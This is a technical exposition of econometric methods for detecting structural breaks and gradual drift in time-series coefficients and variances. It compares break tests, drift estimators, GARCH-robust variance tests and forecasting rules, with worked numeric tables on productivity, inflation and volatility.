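
*Drift and breaks in labor productivity* (Benati, 2007) and *International Evidence on Time-Variation in Trend Labor Productivity Growth* (Wegmüller, 2016) each apply both a break model and a drift model to the same data. Wegmüller studies quarterly growth in output per hour in 15 countries, mostly from 1960 to 2013. The break analysis uses the UDmax and WDmax tests, followed by the sequential procedure. The drift analysis uses a method by James Stock and Mark Watson, which assumes the coefficients follow a random walk and estimates the size of its steps.

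| Country | Break model: average annual growth | Drift model: trend growth |
|---|---|---|
| France | 5.5% until mid-1974, 2.6% until mid-2002, 0.8% afterwards | Falls from 4.9% in 1960 to 0.8% in 2013 |
| Japan | 8.2% until early 1973, 2.5% afterwards | Falls from about 8% in 1960 to 1% in 2013 |
| Canada | 3.0% until the end of 1972, 1.1% afterwards | Estimated drift is zero |
| Australia | 1.5% throughout, no break | Drifts slightly around the average |
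| United States | 1.8% throughout, no break | Weak evidence of drift: 2.4% in the early 1960s, 1.8% by 1980, 1.9% in 2002, 1.6% in 2013 |

For France, the two models give similar estimates of recent growth but different paths to it. In the break model, growth drops to 2.6% in 1974. In the drift model, it declines gradually from 1974 to 1992, levels off until about 2000, and then falls again. For Japan, a forecaster would start from 2.5% growth with the break model and 1% with the drift model, because the break model's figure is an average over 40 years in which, according to the drift model, growth kept falling.

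The break tests find a change in 10 of the 15 countries, and Stock and Watson's drift method finds one in 12 of the 14 with long enough series. Wegmüller suggests that break tests have low power against slow drift, which might explain why only the drift method finds a change in Australia, South Korea and Sweden. But the drift method also relies on a break test. It computes the Exp-W statistic for a single break, simulates that statistic for many amounts of drift, and selects the amount whose median matches the observed value. A sudden break would also raise the statistic and be counted as drift. In Wegmüller's version, the statistic also covers changes in the persistence of growth, which the break analysis does not test. The results for these three countries are therefore evidence of some change, but not specifically of drift.

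A steady decline from 1960 to 2013 would tend to produce an estimated break near 1987, but in six of the ten countries with breaks, the first one falls between late 1969 and late 1974. Something probably did change around then, although growth may have started to decline gradually instead of dropping at once. Other dates reveal very little. Norway's first break, for example, is estimated at 1980, with a 90% interval from 1965 to 2001.

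The American results also depend on the data. Benati finds high growth in the 1950s and 1960s, a slowdown from the early 1970s and a strong recovery from the mid-1990s. With data up to 2013, Wegmüller finds that the recovery was mild and temporary. Wegmüller also reports that Benati tested 12 American productivity series for breaks and found a break only in manufacturing.

### Estimating the path instead of the dates

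An analyst who doesn't know the shape of the change can estimate the parameter's value at every date. *Efficient Estimation of the Parameter Path in Unstable Time Series Models* (Müller and Petalas, 2010) provides a method for a wide range of models, including nonlinear ones. In large samples, the method is the best on average when the changes are small enough that good tests may miss them and the average weights each path by how likely it is under a random walk.

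The estimate of average inflation at each date is a weighted average of the observations before and after that date. With 100 quarters of data and the qLL test's usual setting of c = 10, an observation's weight falls by about 10% with each quarter further from the date. The same computation produces the qLL statistic.

To avoid choosing a single value of c, which sets the assumed amount of drift, Müller and Petalas, in a 2007 version of the paper, compute ten paths, for c = 0, 5, 10 and so on up to 45. They then average the paths, with weights proportional to

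√(2c·e^(−c)/(1 − e^(−2c))) · exp(−qLL(c)/2)

The path for c = 0 is a constant and has a weight of 1. If the qLL statistic for c = 10 equals its 5% critical value of −8.36, the path for c = 10 has a weight of about 2. If the statistic is −4.5, its average when the parameters are constant, the weight is about 0.3. The estimated path therefore flattens as the evidence of change weakens, with no abrupt change at the 5% level.

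The method also gives an approximate 95% band around the path. Müller and Petalas later corrected the band's formula for models in which only some parameters vary. For c = 10 alone, the corrected formula gives a standard error of about 0.45 points in the middle of the inflation sample and 0.63 at the end, compared with 0.2 for the full-sample average. The latest value, which matters most to a forecaster, is the hardest to estimate because no later observations are available.

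An estimated path can mislead in the opposite way to a break date, by making a sudden change look gradual. In an experiment in *Quantitative Methods in Finance*, a coefficient drops from 0.45 to 0.10 at a single date. An estimator that assumes the coefficient follows a random walk spreads the drop over roughly ten years on each side of that date, so the estimated decline begins years before the actual one.

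## Gradual change in the unconditional variance

Error variances, like coefficients, can jump or drift. Testing for a change in variance has the added difficulty that volatility often rises and falls for weeks or months around a constant long-run level. A test has to separate these temporary swings from a change in the level itself.

### Passing swings and lasting change

GARCH models, which Tim Bollerslev introduced in 1986, describe the passing swings. In the simplest version, the variance expected for period t is

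h_t = α₀ + α·e²_(t−1) + β·h_(t−1)

A large error raises the variance expected for the next period, and the effect then fades. The unconditional variance, or long-run average, stays constant at α₀/(1 − α − β). The expected variance moves halfway back to that level in about 14 periods when α = 0.05 and β = 0.9, and in 69 when α is 0.09 instead.

To let the level change too, Robert Engle and Jose Gonzalo Rangel, and separately Cristina Amado and Timo Teräsvirta, multiply the GARCH component by a slow one:

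e_t = z_t·√(h_t·g_t)

Here z_t is independent noise with a variance of one, h_t is a GARCH process, and g_t is a smooth function of time. If h_t averages one, g_t is the unconditional variance at date t. Amado and Teräsvirta build g_t from G, the S-shaped curve that Lin and Terasvirta used for coefficients:

g_t = 1 + δ·G(t/T)

If δ = 0, this is an ordinary GARCH model.

### Testing the squared residuals

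If the errors average zero, the variance at any date is the average of e_t² at that date. Any test for a change in a mean therefore becomes a test for a change in variance when an analyst applies it to squared residuals. The CUSUM-of-squares statistic compares the share of the squares that has accumulated by date k with the share of the time that has passed:

D_k = (ê_1² + … + ê_k²)/(ê_1² + … + ê_T²) − k/T

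Suppose the variance falls from 1 to 0.5 over 200 observations. If it drops all at once halfway through, the first half of the sample contains two thirds of the expected sum of squares, so D_k is about 0.17 at the midpoint. If it falls in a straight line, the first half contains 58%, and D_k is about 0.08 there.

In 1994, Carla Inclán and George Tiao proposed multiplying the largest absolute value of D_k by √(T/2) and rejecting constancy when the result exceeds 1.36. In the example, the midpoint value is typically 1.67 for the jump and 0.83 for the ramp. To find several breaks, they repeat the test:

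1. Compute D_k at every date and note where it is furthest from zero.
2. If the statistic there is significant, divide the sample at that date.
3. Repeat the test in each part until no part shows a significant change.
4. Retest each date using only the data between its two neighbours, drop the dates that are no longer significant, and continue until the list settles.

Like Bai and Perron's sequence, this procedure can represent a long drift only as a staircase.

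The factor √(T/2) is correct only for independent normal errors, whose squares have a variance of 2σ⁴. In general, the variance of the squares is (κ − 1)σ⁴, where κ is the kurtosis, a measure of how often extreme values occur. It equals 3 for a normal distribution and is often much higher for financial returns. Andreu Sansó and colleagues corrected the test in 2004. As Ben Hajria, Khardani and Raïssi (2017), in *Testing for breaks in variance structures with smooth changes*, present it, the corrected statistic is the largest value of

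|C_k − (k/T)·C_T| / √(T·(η − σ̂⁴))

where C_k is the sum of the first k squared residuals and η is the average fourth power of the residuals. GARCH effects require a further correction, because they make neighbouring squares correlated. The denominator then has to contain the long-run variance of the squares, and Sansó and colleagues proposed a version for this case too.

According to large-sample theory, the tests fail badly without these corrections. The table gives the share of samples in which each version rejects at the 5% level when the unconditional variance is constant. "Mild" and "strong" GARCH are the two processes above, with α = 0.05 and α = 0.09.

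| Errors | Kurtosis | Inclán-Tiao | Corrected for fat tails | Corrected for GARCH too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, normal | 3 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Independent, fat tails | 10 | 81% | 5% | 5% |
| Mild GARCH | 3.2 | 77% | 73% | 5% |
| Strong GARCH | 16.1 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 5% |

In the mild case, the kurtosis is so close to that of a normal distribution that checking only for fat tails would miss the problem. Almost all of the false rejections come from the correlation between squared values.

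For the sup-Wald version, Abi Morshed and colleagues subtract the sample average from the series, square the result, and test the squares for a change in mean, correcting for correlation. Because sup-Wald divides by λ(1 − λ), it rejects at a smaller deviation than the corrected CUSUM test does near the ends of the sample. With 15% trimming, it requires a larger deviation than the CUSUM test between about 30% and 70% of the way through the sample.

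A shift in the mean can look like a change in variance. Suppose inflation has a constant variance of 4, but its mean falls by 2 points a fifth of the way through the sample. The average squared deviation from the full-sample mean is then 6.6 before the shift and 4.2 after it. Abi Morshed and colleagues therefore estimate any break in the mean first and subtract a separate mean from the data on each side of the break.

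Variance tests are less prone than mean tests to a collapse in power after a large change. A mean can shift by any multiple of the noise, but the noise in squared residuals grows with the variance itself. With independent normal errors and one break, the apparent correlation between neighbouring squares never exceeds one third, however large the break, so the automatic bandwidth stays fairly short. If GARCH effects create real correlation, the bandwidth is longer and variance tests are less protected against the collapse in power.

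### How much power fat tails and GARCH remove

In the example, the average variance is 0.75, so the squares of normal errors have a variance of about 2 × 0.75² = 1.125. The usual noncentrality formula then gives 200 × 0.5²/(4 × 1.125) = 11.1 for the jump and a quarter of that for the ramp. The table's values are for an analyst who tests for a change at the midpoint and knows the long-run variance of the squares.

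| Errors | Noise in the squares, relative to normal errors | Noncentrality, jump | Noncentrality, ramp | Power, jump | Power, ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, normal | 1 | 11.1 | 2.8 | 92% | 38% |
| Independent, kurtosis 10 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 35% | 12% |
| Mild GARCH | 4.2 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 37% | 13% |
| Strong GARCH | about 540 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 5% | 5% |

Halving the variance is a large change in economic terms, but the test usually fails to detect it if the fall is gradual, even with normal errors. The figure for strong GARCH is a long-sample value and overstates the noise in 200 observations. A more exact figure would still leave the test with low power, because swings in volatility that take 69 days to fade by half look much like a slow change in level in a 200-day sample. A test on squared returns would need about 76,000 observations, or 300 years of daily trading, for 80%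 power against the jump.

### Whether to fit the GARCH model first

An analyst can reduce this noise by fitting a GARCH model and dividing each squared error by its expected variance. If the model is right, the standardised squares are close to independent. But a GARCH model fitted to data with a changing variance level can absorb the change.

Silvennoinen and Teräsvirta (2015), in *Testing constancy of unconditional variance in volatility models*, compare tests applied before and after fitting a GARCH model. The test after fitting regresses the standardised squares on t/T, its square and its cube, together with terms that allow for the estimation of the GARCH parameters. The statistic is the sample size times the R² of this regression. The test before fitting uses the same three powers of time but divides each squared error by the average of all the squared errors.

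The test after fitting rejects too often, especially when the GARCH swings are strong. With 2,500 observations, the critical value for a true size of 5% is 10.8 under mild GARCH and 13.7 under strong GARCH, compared with 9.5 in the standard table. Analysts cannot make this adjustment exactly, because it depends on the unknown GARCH parameters. After adjusting the critical values, Silvennoinen and Teräsvirta found the following power against a rise in variance centred on the middle of the sample. In the gradual case, most of the rise takes place over about 60% of the sample.

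| Rise in unconditional variance | Mild GARCH, gradual | Mild GARCH, sudden | Strong GARCH, gradual | Strong GARCH, sudden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 2 times its old level | 94% | 91% | 17% | 16% |
| To 5 times | 99% | 95% | 45% | 35% |
| To 17 times | 100% | 99% | 80% | 65% |

Unusually, gradual change is easier to detect here than a sudden break. One likely reason is that three powers of time fit an S-shaped curve more closely than a step. But the strength of the GARCH effects matters far more than the shape of the change. When they are strong, ten years of daily data are usually not enough to detect a doubling of the variance.

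Silvennoinen and Teräsvirta report much better results for the test before fitting. With strong GARCH and 2,500 observations, its lowest power against a change at mid-sample is 97.7%, even at the 1% level. They also find hardly any size distortion and recommend testing before fitting a GARCH model. However, they simulated the test's critical values from independent normal errors, which have no GARCH effects, and the statistic allows for fat tails but not for correlated squares. By the large-sample theory behind the false-rejection table, the test would therefore reject at the 1% level in about 98% of strong-GARCH samples with constant unconditional variance, which is almost exactly the reported power. A midpoint test on the squares with the correct size would detect a doubling of the variance in only about 8% of strong-GARCH samples, compared with 16% or 17% for the test after fitting.

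The recommendation is still sound when there are no GARCH effects, as in many quarterly regressions. With 50 independent normal observations, the simulated 5% critical value is 7.97, close to the 7.81 in the standard table, and Silvennoinen and Teräsvirta find that the test has reasonable power against large increases in variance that occur in the middle of the sample or later.

Their application shows that absorption can hide a real change from the test after fitting. The volatility of the Indonesian, Korean and Taiwanese exchange rates against the dollar rose sharply in the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98. In daily data from 1994 to June 2000, the test after fitting rejects constancy only for the Korean won, and only at the 5% level, although the change is obvious in a plot. The test before fitting strongly rejects constancy for all three currencies. These rejections are probably correct,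 but the test would probably also have rejected if there had only been strong GARCH swings.

### Finding a break in a variance that also drifts

Ben Hajria and colleagues test whether the variance jumped at some date, and their null hypothesis allows smooth change. In their simulations, the variance rises smoothly, with a slight wave, to about six times its starting level. The fat-tail-corrected CUSUM test rejects in 24% of samples with 50 observations, 57% with 100 and 90% with 200. They count these as false rejections because no break occurred. The rejections are correct for an analyst who wants to know only whether the variance was constant, and they show that a test built for breaks can detect a large, smooth change in variance.

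To isolate the breaks, they fit a low-order polynomial in time to the squared residuals, divide each squared residual by the fitted variance, and apply the CUSUM test to the result. This version rejects in 1% to 5.5% of samples without a break. But when they add a jump at mid-sample that more than doubles the variance, the test detects it in only 10% of samples with 100 observations and 20% with 200. The polynomial absorbs most of the jump, because a cubic can reproduce 86% of the variation in a step at the midpoint.

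An alternative is to test only a short stretch of data, over which the drift is negligible. Their theory allows a stretch that grows no faster than the sample size to the power 2/3. For a sample of 250 quarters, taking that rate literally gives a stretch of 40 quarters, which is very little data for a variance test.

The standard test finds a variance break in two American series, with statistics of 4.14 for monthly changes in the real money stock and 2.39 for quarterly changes in foreign direct investment. After the polynomial correction, the statistics are 1.26 and 1.45, against a critical value of 1.33. Smooth change alone could therefore explain the result for the money series, whereas the investment series seems to contain a break as well. Because the corrected test has low power, the result for money is weak evidence that its variance never jumped.

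### When a changing variance disturbs tests of coefficients

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a coefficient changed when only the variance did. The Chow test assumes the same error variance on both sides of the candidate date. If there are n₁ observations with variance σ₁² before the date and n₂ with variance σ₂² after it, the true variance of the difference between the two averages, divided by the variance that the test assumes, is

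(n₂σ₁² + n₁σ₂²)/(n₁σ₁² + n₂σ₂²)

With 50 observations before the date, 500 after it, and a variance that halves, this ratio is 1.75 because the shorter part of the sample is also the noisier one, and the test underestimates the variance of that part's average. If the two parts are equally long, the ratio is always 1.

Bação (2006), in *The Performance of Structural Change Tests*, simulated the Wald version of the Chow test at a nominal size of 5% in a regression of a series on its own previous value. The coefficients are constant, so every rejection is false. In the table, the true coefficient on the previous value is zero.

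| Observations before and after | Variance halves | Variance constant | Variance rises by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 500 | 16.9% | 4.8% | 1.4% |
| 50 and 100 | 8.1% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| 50 and 50 | 4.5% | 5.1% | 4.8% |
| 50 and 25 | 2.2% | 4.9% | 6.8% |
| 50 and 5 | 0.5% | 4.3% | 9.7% |

The test can therefore reject too often or too rarely, depending on which part is noisier. Persistence makes this worse. If the coefficient on the previous value is 0.9, the 16.9% in the first row rises to 25.7%, and the test rejects in 8.6% of samples even when the variance is constant. Bação advises against the Chow test when the variance changes and points to an alternative that estimates the variance separately on each side. This alternative removes the effect of the changing variance but not that of persistence.

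A gradual change in variance distorts the test less than the worst cases in the table. Suppose the error variance falls linearly from 1 to 0.5 in a test for a change in the mean. At a candidate date 15% of the way through the sample, the variance of the one-break comparison is 23% higher than a test with a single variance estimate assumes, and at 85% it is 23% lower. These errors partly offset each other in a test that searches over all dates.

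*Testing for change in mean of heteroskedastic time series* (Boutahar, 2018) finds similarly modest effects from a much larger change. Boutahar applies a CUSUM test for a change in mean to series with a constant mean and a standard deviation that triples two thirds of the way through the sample. With 1,000 observations, the test rejects in 6.3% of samples whether the variance changes suddenly or smoothly, and in 4.1% when the variance is constant. Boutahar concludes from a theorem that the usual critical value remains valid, but the proof requires each tenth of the sample to contain a tenth of the total variance, which is not true when the variance changes. The excess rejections do not fade between 500 and 1,000 observations, which suggests that this small error is permanent.

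Hansen's *Testing for structural change in conditional models* (1998) shows that the usual critical values of the sup-F, average, exponential and Nyblom tests are also invalid if the distribution of the regressors changes, even if the coefficients are constant. In a regression on lagged values, a change in the error variance changes the distribution of the regressors, because the lagged values contain past errors.

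Leaving out lags can also cause false rejections. Abi Morshed and colleagues simulated series that depend on their four previous values, with constant coefficients and variance, and fitted a model with only one lag. They call a test on the fitted model conditional and a test on the series itself unconditional, which is unrelated to the use of these terms in GARCH. When dependence is weakest in their designs, the conditional test for a change in the mean equation falsely rejects in 43% of samples with 100 observations and 51% with 1,000. The unconditional test for the mean rejects in 16% and 9%, respectively. For the variance, the conditional test rejects in 11% to 12% of samples and the unconditional test in 6% to 8%.

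Abi Morshed and colleagues therefore recommend unconditional tests as a complement to the usual ones. However, the two kinds test for different things. If the coefficient on a series' previous value rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the unconditional variance of the series increases by 47% even though the shocks are no larger.

### What bootstrap corrections achieve

The wild bootstrap produces critical values that allow for a changing variance, even when the analyst does not know how it changed. To build each artificial sample, the analyst takes the constant-coefficient fit and multiplies each residual by +1 or −1 at random. Each artificial error has the same magnitude as the residual on that date, so noisy periods remain noisy whether the variance jumped or drifted.

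O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, report that this method works well for the sup-F test in a wide range of models, including some with large coefficients on lagged values. Boldea, Cornea-Madeira and Hall (2019), in *Bootstrapping structural change tests*, prove that it is valid in large samples for sup-Wald tests and for tests of an additional break. They compare a recursive version, which generates each lagged value from the artificial data, with a fixed-regressor version, which keeps the actual lagged values.

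In one of their designs, the error variance doubles a third of the way through the sample and the coefficients are constant. At the 5% level, the recursive version rejects in 5.6% of samples with 120 observations and 5.1% with 480. The fixed-regressor version rejects in 8.3% and 6.5%. The recursive version's rejection rates are closer to 5% here, but the fixed-regressor version is valid under weaker assumptions.

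The bootstrap corrects the size of a test but cannot recover the power lost to extra noise. When the coefficients change slightly in the same model with 120 observations, the test rejects in 48% of samples if the variance is constant and in 34% if it doubles.

Georgiev and colleagues point out that Bai and Perron's method requires a constant unconditional variance, which they consider a serious limitation for financial data. They prove that the fixed-regressor wild bootstrap gives sup-F and Nyblom tests the correct size in large samples under both sudden and smooth variance changes. They also correct Hansen's original justification of the bootstrap for highly persistent regressors. With such regressors, the bootstrap's critical values are right for the path the regressors took, not for an average over all possible paths.

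Randomly changing the signs of the residuals doesn't help test the variance itself, because every set of artificial errors then has the same squares as the original residuals. A variance test needs a different bootstrap or an explicit estimate of the noise in the squares.

### The decline in American output volatility

Hansen dated the fall in the error variance of US output growth to a single break in 1983. Abi Morshed and colleagues cite several other studies that date breaks in US series to the early or mid-1980s, including one by Margaret McConnell and Gabriel Perez-Quiros. Olivier Blanchard and John Simon instead argued in 2001 that output volatility had been declining since the 1950s, with an interruption in the 1970s and early 1980s.

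A sample of realistic length can show that volatility fell but can hardly show how fast. Suppose there are 200 quarters of independent normal errors whose variance falls from 14.8 to 4.9, Hansen's two values, with the change centred on the middle of the sample. The noncentrality of the midpoint test is about 25 if the variance dropped at once and 20 if it declined over ten years, so the test would almost certainly detect either change. The noncentrality for distinguishing the two paths is only about 1.4. Even an analyst who knew which two paths to compare would find a significant difference in only about 22% of samples, and fat tails would reduce that further. A precise break date for the Great Moderation therefore depends heavily on assuming that the variance changed abruptly.

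It is less clear whether other series changed in the same way. In the published version of their paper, Abi Morshed and colleagues examine US unemployment, industrial production growth and interest rates. They report that the unconditional test finds no variance break in any of them, while most conditional tests find one, at dates that vary with the model. In the earlier version, they suggested that such breaks are either false rejections or changes that had no lasting effect on volatility. Another possible explanation is that their unconditional test has low power, because it has to allow for both fat tails and correlated squares. Interest rates were also exceptionally volatile around 1980 and then calmed down. The test may have missed this because a one-break test is weak against a temporary change.

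### Consequences for volatility forecasts

A GARCH forecast starts from current volatility and reverts to the unconditional variance at a rate determined by α + β. Misspecifying the unconditional variance therefore distorts long-horizon forecasts, and it can also distort the estimate of α + β. In Silvennoinen and Teräsvirta's mild-GARCH simulations, the true value of α + β is 0.95, but the average estimate reaches 1 when the unconditional variance rises ninefold early or midway through the sample and the model ignores the change.

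With α + β = 0.95, about a third of a jump in volatility remains after 21 trading days and less than 1% after 100. With an estimate of 0.999, about 98% remains after 21 days and 90% after 100. A forecaster who ignores a change in the unconditional variance may therefore treat every jump in volatility as nearly permanent.

The shape of the change determines the level to which the forecast returns. Suppose the variance has fallen from 1 to 0.5 over the sample and will stay at 0.5. The table shows long-horizon forecasts, ignoring estimation error, and how often a nominal 95% interval would contain the outcome if the errors were normal.

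| How the variance fell | What the forecaster assumes | Forecast variance | Coverage of a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump or ramp | Constant level | 0.75 | 98% |
| Jump at the midpoint | One break | 0.50 | 95% |
| Ramp | One break | 0.625 | 97% |
| Ramp | The same straight line continues for another half-sample | 0.25 | 83% |

Fitting a step to a gradual decline is a fairly harmless mistake here. Extrapolating the decline beyond the sample is much riskier, because the straight line would reach a variance of zero after another full sample length. The S-shaped curve avoids this by levelling off, but a forecaster in the middle of the transition has little evidence about where it will end.

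For American output, the choice of model matters little if the decline in volatility ended long ago, because both models then give the same later level. It would have mattered in the mid-1980s. Halfway through a ten-year decline, a forecaster who believed that volatility had already finished falling would have published intervals about 30% too narrow.

Forecasting evidence favours models that let the level of volatility change over time. Boutahar reports that Cătălin Stărică and Clive Granger modelled the daily volatility of the S&P 500 index with a mean and variance that change in steps, and that their forecasts were better than those of a GARCH(1,1) model with a constant level. *Choosing between persistent and stationary volatility* uses kernel methods to estimate a slowly moving component of volatility and finds that the remaining GARCH-type swings are weaker than researchers had thought.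 Its out-of-sample forecasts also support a moving level. Neither result shows whether steps or smooth curves forecast better, because the first compares steps with a constant level and the second compares persistent with stationary volatility.

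## What a test result is worth to a forecaster

A forecaster who tests for a change usually wants to know whether to keep using the older data. Data from before a change bias the forecast, but dropping them leaves fewer observations and a noisier estimate. A break test at the 5% level does not compare this bias with the added noise.

### When old data start to hurt

Suppose the mean of a series shifted by δ at a known date, with a share π of the T observations before it. The average of all the data misses the new level by πδ, so its expected squared error is π²δ² + σ²/T. The average of the post-break data has no bias, but its error is σ²/((1 − π)T). Dropping the old data therefore pays when

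T · π(1 − π) · δ²/σ² > 1

The left side is the noncentrality of a test at the break date. When the noncentrality equals 1, a test at the 5% level has only 17% power, so many breaks worth acting on will not be significant.

*Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?* (Boot and Pick, 2019) builds a test around this break-even point. The null hypothesis is that the full-sample and post-break forecasts are equally accurate, not that the coefficients are constant. The noncentrality is 1 under this null, which raises the 5% critical value for a known break date from 3.84 to 7.00. The statistic also weights each coefficient's change by the current value of its regressor, because changes that offset each other do not affect the forecast.

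With a higher critical value, a forecaster is less likely to drop old data needlessly but more likely to keep old data that make the forecast worse. A forecaster who cares equally about both mistakes would use a lower one. The Wald statistic exceeds the noncentrality by 1 on average, so a natural rule is to drop the old data when the statistic is above 2, which is a test at the 16% level.

The table compares these rules for 100 quarters of inflation with a possible break at the midpoint and independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. It shows the expected squared error that each rule adds to the unavoidable noise variance of 4.

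| True shift | Always use all data | Always use last 50 quarters | Drop old data if Wald > 2 | Drop if Wald > 3.84 | Drop if Wald > 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.040 | 0.080 | 0.063 | 0.051 | 0.043 |
| 0.4 points | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.088 | 0.090 | 0.087 |
| 0.8 points | 0.200 | 0.080 | 0.106 | 0.137 | 0.177 |
| 1 point | 0.290 | 0.080 | 0.100 | 0.134 | 0.199 |
| 2 points | 1.040 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.081 | 0.087 |

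When the shift is 0.4 points, always keeping the old data and always dropping it give equally good forecasts. Testing first does worse than either, because the forecaster tends to drop the old data in the samples where chance exaggerates the shift. When the shift is 1 point, using the usual 5% test adds two thirds more to the forecast error than always using only the last 50 quarters.

However, ignoring a 1-point shift raises the total squared error only from 4.08 to 4.29, or about 5%, even though a test at the right date would detect that shift 71% of the time. For a midpoint break in 100 observations, each additional unit of noncentrality increases the squared error of a forecast that ignores the break by only 1% of the noise variance.

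### The same calculation for a ramp

If the mean instead rises in a straight line by δ over the sample, the full-sample average is δ/2 below the current level and the average of the last half is δ/4 below it. Halving the sample doubles the variance of the average, so using only the last half pays when

δ²/4 − δ²/16 > σ²/T, or T·δ²/σ² > 5.3

Against a ramp, the midpoint test has a noncentrality of T·δ²/(16σ²). At this point that equals one third, which gives the test a power of about 9%, barely above its size. The gap between the changes a test can detect and the changes that matter to a forecaster is therefore wider for gradual change than for a break. With a 1-point ramp, the midpoint test fails to reject in three samples out of four, yet forecasting from only the last half of the sample cuts the added error from 0.29 to 0.14.

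A forecaster who knew that the path was a ramp could choose the window more carefully. The best window is a share w of the sample, where w³ = 2σ²/(T·δ²). This gives 43 quarters for a 1-point ramp and 27 for a 2-point ramp. The best window shrinks less than proportionally as the drift grows, because w depends on the cube root of 1/δ².

### When the break date is an estimate

An unknown break date makes truncation riskier. The forecaster throws away useful data if the estimated date is too late, and keeps some old data if it is too early, which adds bias but also reduces noise. Boot and Pick use simulations to find how large a break must be before the forecast from an estimated post-break sample is as accurate as the full-sample forecast. For the inflation example, their large-sample results give the following shifts.

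| Share of sample before the break | Break-even shift, date known | Break-even shift, date estimated | Chance that the Wald statistic at the true date exceeds 8.85 | Boot and Pick's 5% critical value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.56 points | 1.67 points | 51% | 23.71 |
| 25% | 0.46 points | 1.18 points | 34% | 20.99 |
| 50% | 0.40 points | 0.78 points | 15% | 16.74 |
| 75% | 0.46 points | 0.66 points | 6% | 13.30 |
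| 85% | 0.56 points | 0.66 points | 4% | 11.37 |

The fourth column uses the break-even shift for an estimated date and the usual sup-Wald critical value. If a break of this size comes early, the test will reject more than half the time, even though the forecaster would do no better by acting on the result. The test will nearly always miss a late break of the same size, which is about to become worth modelling. It treats early and late breaks symmetrically, but they affect forecasts very differently.

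The asymmetry comes partly from trimming. If the break is 85% of the way through the sample, trimming excludes later dates from the search, so any error in the estimated date lengthens the estimation window. If the break is 15% of the way through, trimming excludes earlier dates, so any error shortens the window.

Boot and Pick examined how many breaks matter in practice, using 130 monthly American series from 1960 to 2015. They forecast one month ahead from rolling windows of 120 months, using autoregressions with one or six lags, and tested for a break in the intercept. With one lag, the sup-Wald test found a break in 21.9% of the windows and their test in 10.2%. With six lags, the figures were 11.4% and 3.7%. By the standard of their test, between half and two thirds of the breaks the sup-Wald test found are irrelevant for forecasting.

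Acting on fewer breaks also improved the forecasts. In windows where at least one test found a break, replacing sup-Wald with the stricter test lowered the squared forecast error by an average of 5.2% with one lag and 7.1% with six. The largest gains, 12% and 15%, were in interest rates and exchange rates. These figures compare two ways of deciding when to truncate, so they do not show whether truncating after the stricter test is better than never truncating.

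The improvement is the opposite of what one would expect from the known-date table, where the stricter critical value does worse for shifts of 0.8 points or more. Badly estimated dates and breaks early in the window probably explain much of the difference.

Estimated dates also make forecast intervals too narrow. Elliott and Müller studied the common practice of treating the estimated break date as the true one when testing a hypothesis about the post-break mean. A nominal 5% test can then reject a true hypothesis in about 29% of samples. For breaks smaller than five standard errors of the full-sample mean (1 point in the inflation example), the rejection rate exceeds 10% wherever the break falls in the sample. Testing for a break first raises the highest rejection rates considerably.

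Their own method uses standard inference when the evidence for a large break is strong, and otherwise uses a test that allows for the unknown break date. It gives a 95% interval of 1.99% to 3.37% for the current average of American productivity growth, compared with 1.97% to 3.27% from the usual method. The correction is small here, but a forecaster would have to compute it to know that.

### Keeping some of the old data

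Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, prove that the best estimation window often includes some observations from before the break, even if the forecaster knows the break date. These older data are most useful when the shift is small, the post-break sample is short, and the noise was lower before the break than after it. The proof assumes that the regressors are unrelated to past and future errors. This rules out lagged values of the series as regressors, so Pesaran and Timmermann rely on simulations for other cases.

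By Hansen's estimates, the error variance of US output growth fell by two thirds in 1983. If average growth had not changed and both periods were equally long, the average of all the data would be no more precise than the average of the later half. Weighting each observation by the inverse of its variance would give an estimate with a quarter less variance than either average. A break in variance alone can therefore justify reweighting past data, but not discarding them.

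For a break in the mean at a known date, the best combination of the full-sample and post-break forecasts gives the full-sample forecast a weight of 1/(1 + ζ), where ζ is the noncentrality. At the break-even point, both forecasts get equal weight, and the added error in the inflation example falls from 0.08 to 0.06. In practice, the forecaster has to replace ζ with the Wald statistic. Boot and Pick found that this combination beats the pure post-break forecast for nearly all break sizes and dates. After a rejection by the sup-Wald test, the combination reduced squared errors in their data by just under 2%.

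Hashem Pesaran, Andreas Pick and Mikhail Pranovich published these weights in 2013. They also derived robust weights, which average over possible break dates, because the original weights depend heavily on the date. If the break is large and every date is equally likely, the robust weight on an observation a fraction s of the way through the sample is −ln(1 − s)/T. The last tenth of the sample then gets 33% of the weight and the last half gets 85%. Boot and Pick report that the robust weights gave substantially more accurate forecasts than the date-specific ones in the 2013 application.

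Averaging forecasts from windows of every length produces the same logarithmic weights. Pesaran and Timmermann recommend averaging across windows for small breaks, with either equal weights or more weight on windows whose recent forecasts were accurate. For a large and clear break, they expect a single window chosen by its recent accuracy to work well. They advise using windows with at least two or three observations per coefficient.

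### Which rule suits which kind of change

The next table again shows the error added to the noise variance of 4 in the inflation example, this time for five simple rules that don't involve a test. The exponential rule reduces an observation's weight by 5% for each quarter of age, and the averaging rule takes the mean of the forecasts from windows of 25, 50, 75 and 100 quarters. The jumps and the ramp are 2 points, and the random walk has steps of 0.2 points. In the last column, inflation switches between 1.41 points above and 1.41 points below its long-run average, with a probability of 0.9 of staying in each state.

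| Rule | No change | Jump 50 quarters ago | Jump 10 quarters ago | Ramp | Random walk | Random switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 quarters | 0.04 | 1.04 | 3.28 | 1.04 | 1.39 | 2.05 |
| Last 50 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 2.64 | 0.33 | 0.77 | 2.09 |
| Last 25 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1.60 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 2.11 |
| Exponential, 5% | 0.10 | 0.12 | 1.53 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.81 |
| Average of four windows | 0.06 | 0.23 | 2.57 | 0.45 | 0.79 | 1.97 |

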